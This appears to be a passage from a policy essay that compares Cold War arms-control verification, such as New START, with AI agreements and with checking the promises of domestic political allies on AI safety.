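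Two 1972 treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to count missiles and launchers, and both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. This worked even when one side cheated. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile defence treaty prohibited it. The Soviet government denied the violation for years but admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries went further, destroying nearly 2,700 missiles and stationing inspectors outside each other's missile factories.

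The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned an entire class of weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992.

The last of the big nuclear treaties, New START, took effect in 2011. The table compares it with the two AI agreements.

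| | Pro-Human AI Declaration | US–China AI dialogue | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they agreed | 33 principles | Talks, an alert channel and an exchange of testing methods | At most 1,550 deployed warheads each |
| Conditions on conduct | None stated | None published | Report changes to the arsenal; do not obstruct satellites |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named | Each side, with up to 18 inspections a year |
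| How to leave | Not described | Not described | Three months' notice |

New START had every safeguard on the list and still broke down. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. But the United States knew that inspections had stopped and could plan accordingly, whereas a country that relies on an unchecked promise may learn too late that it has been broken.

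AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Large data centres are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity, so inspectors could count and visit them under a treaty. But the same chips can train a forbidden system or forecast the weather, and someone can copy a finished system onto a few disks. A pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions is harder still to check, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target.

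### Checking a domestic ally

A campaign can see a good deal of what a domestic ally does. Congress publishes how each member votes, candidates and committees have to declare many of their donations, and reporters notice when a politician changes his mind. An ally's private promises to the president are much harder to discover, and the campaign has no way to check his intentions directly.

The safest demands are therefore those that an ally can meet only in public. If the nationalist group in the earlier example promises to bring four senators to vote for a particular bill, everyone will know within minutes of the vote whether it did. A promise to "support human control of AI" can't be checked this way. Neither can a promise to keep research confidential, because a partner can pass the research on without leaving a trace, so a group should not share research based on a limited agreement.

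Nuclear rivals also had time to respond to cheating. A hidden radar took years to build, and a few extra missiles would not have let either side win a war. A politician can abandon a coalition in a single vote, and the resulting law may be in force for decades. The coalition could publicise what he did and refuse to work with him again, but this would matter only if he needed the coalition for something else. The Soviet Union kept most of its promises partly because the United States could have responded to cheating by building more weapons, and a safety group has no comparable threat to use against a president.

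Inspections worked in both directions, and a domestic agreement would have to as well. A conservative group may suspect that its safety partners work for Democratic donors, or that they will trade away its child-safety demands once they have a rule on powerful models. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Axios that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good law on children's online safety. A safety group that wanted her support could disclose its funding and promise in writing to consult parents before accepting any compromise. The group could then more easily ask a nationalist partner for the same openness, and it would learn something about him from his answer before it depended on his votes.
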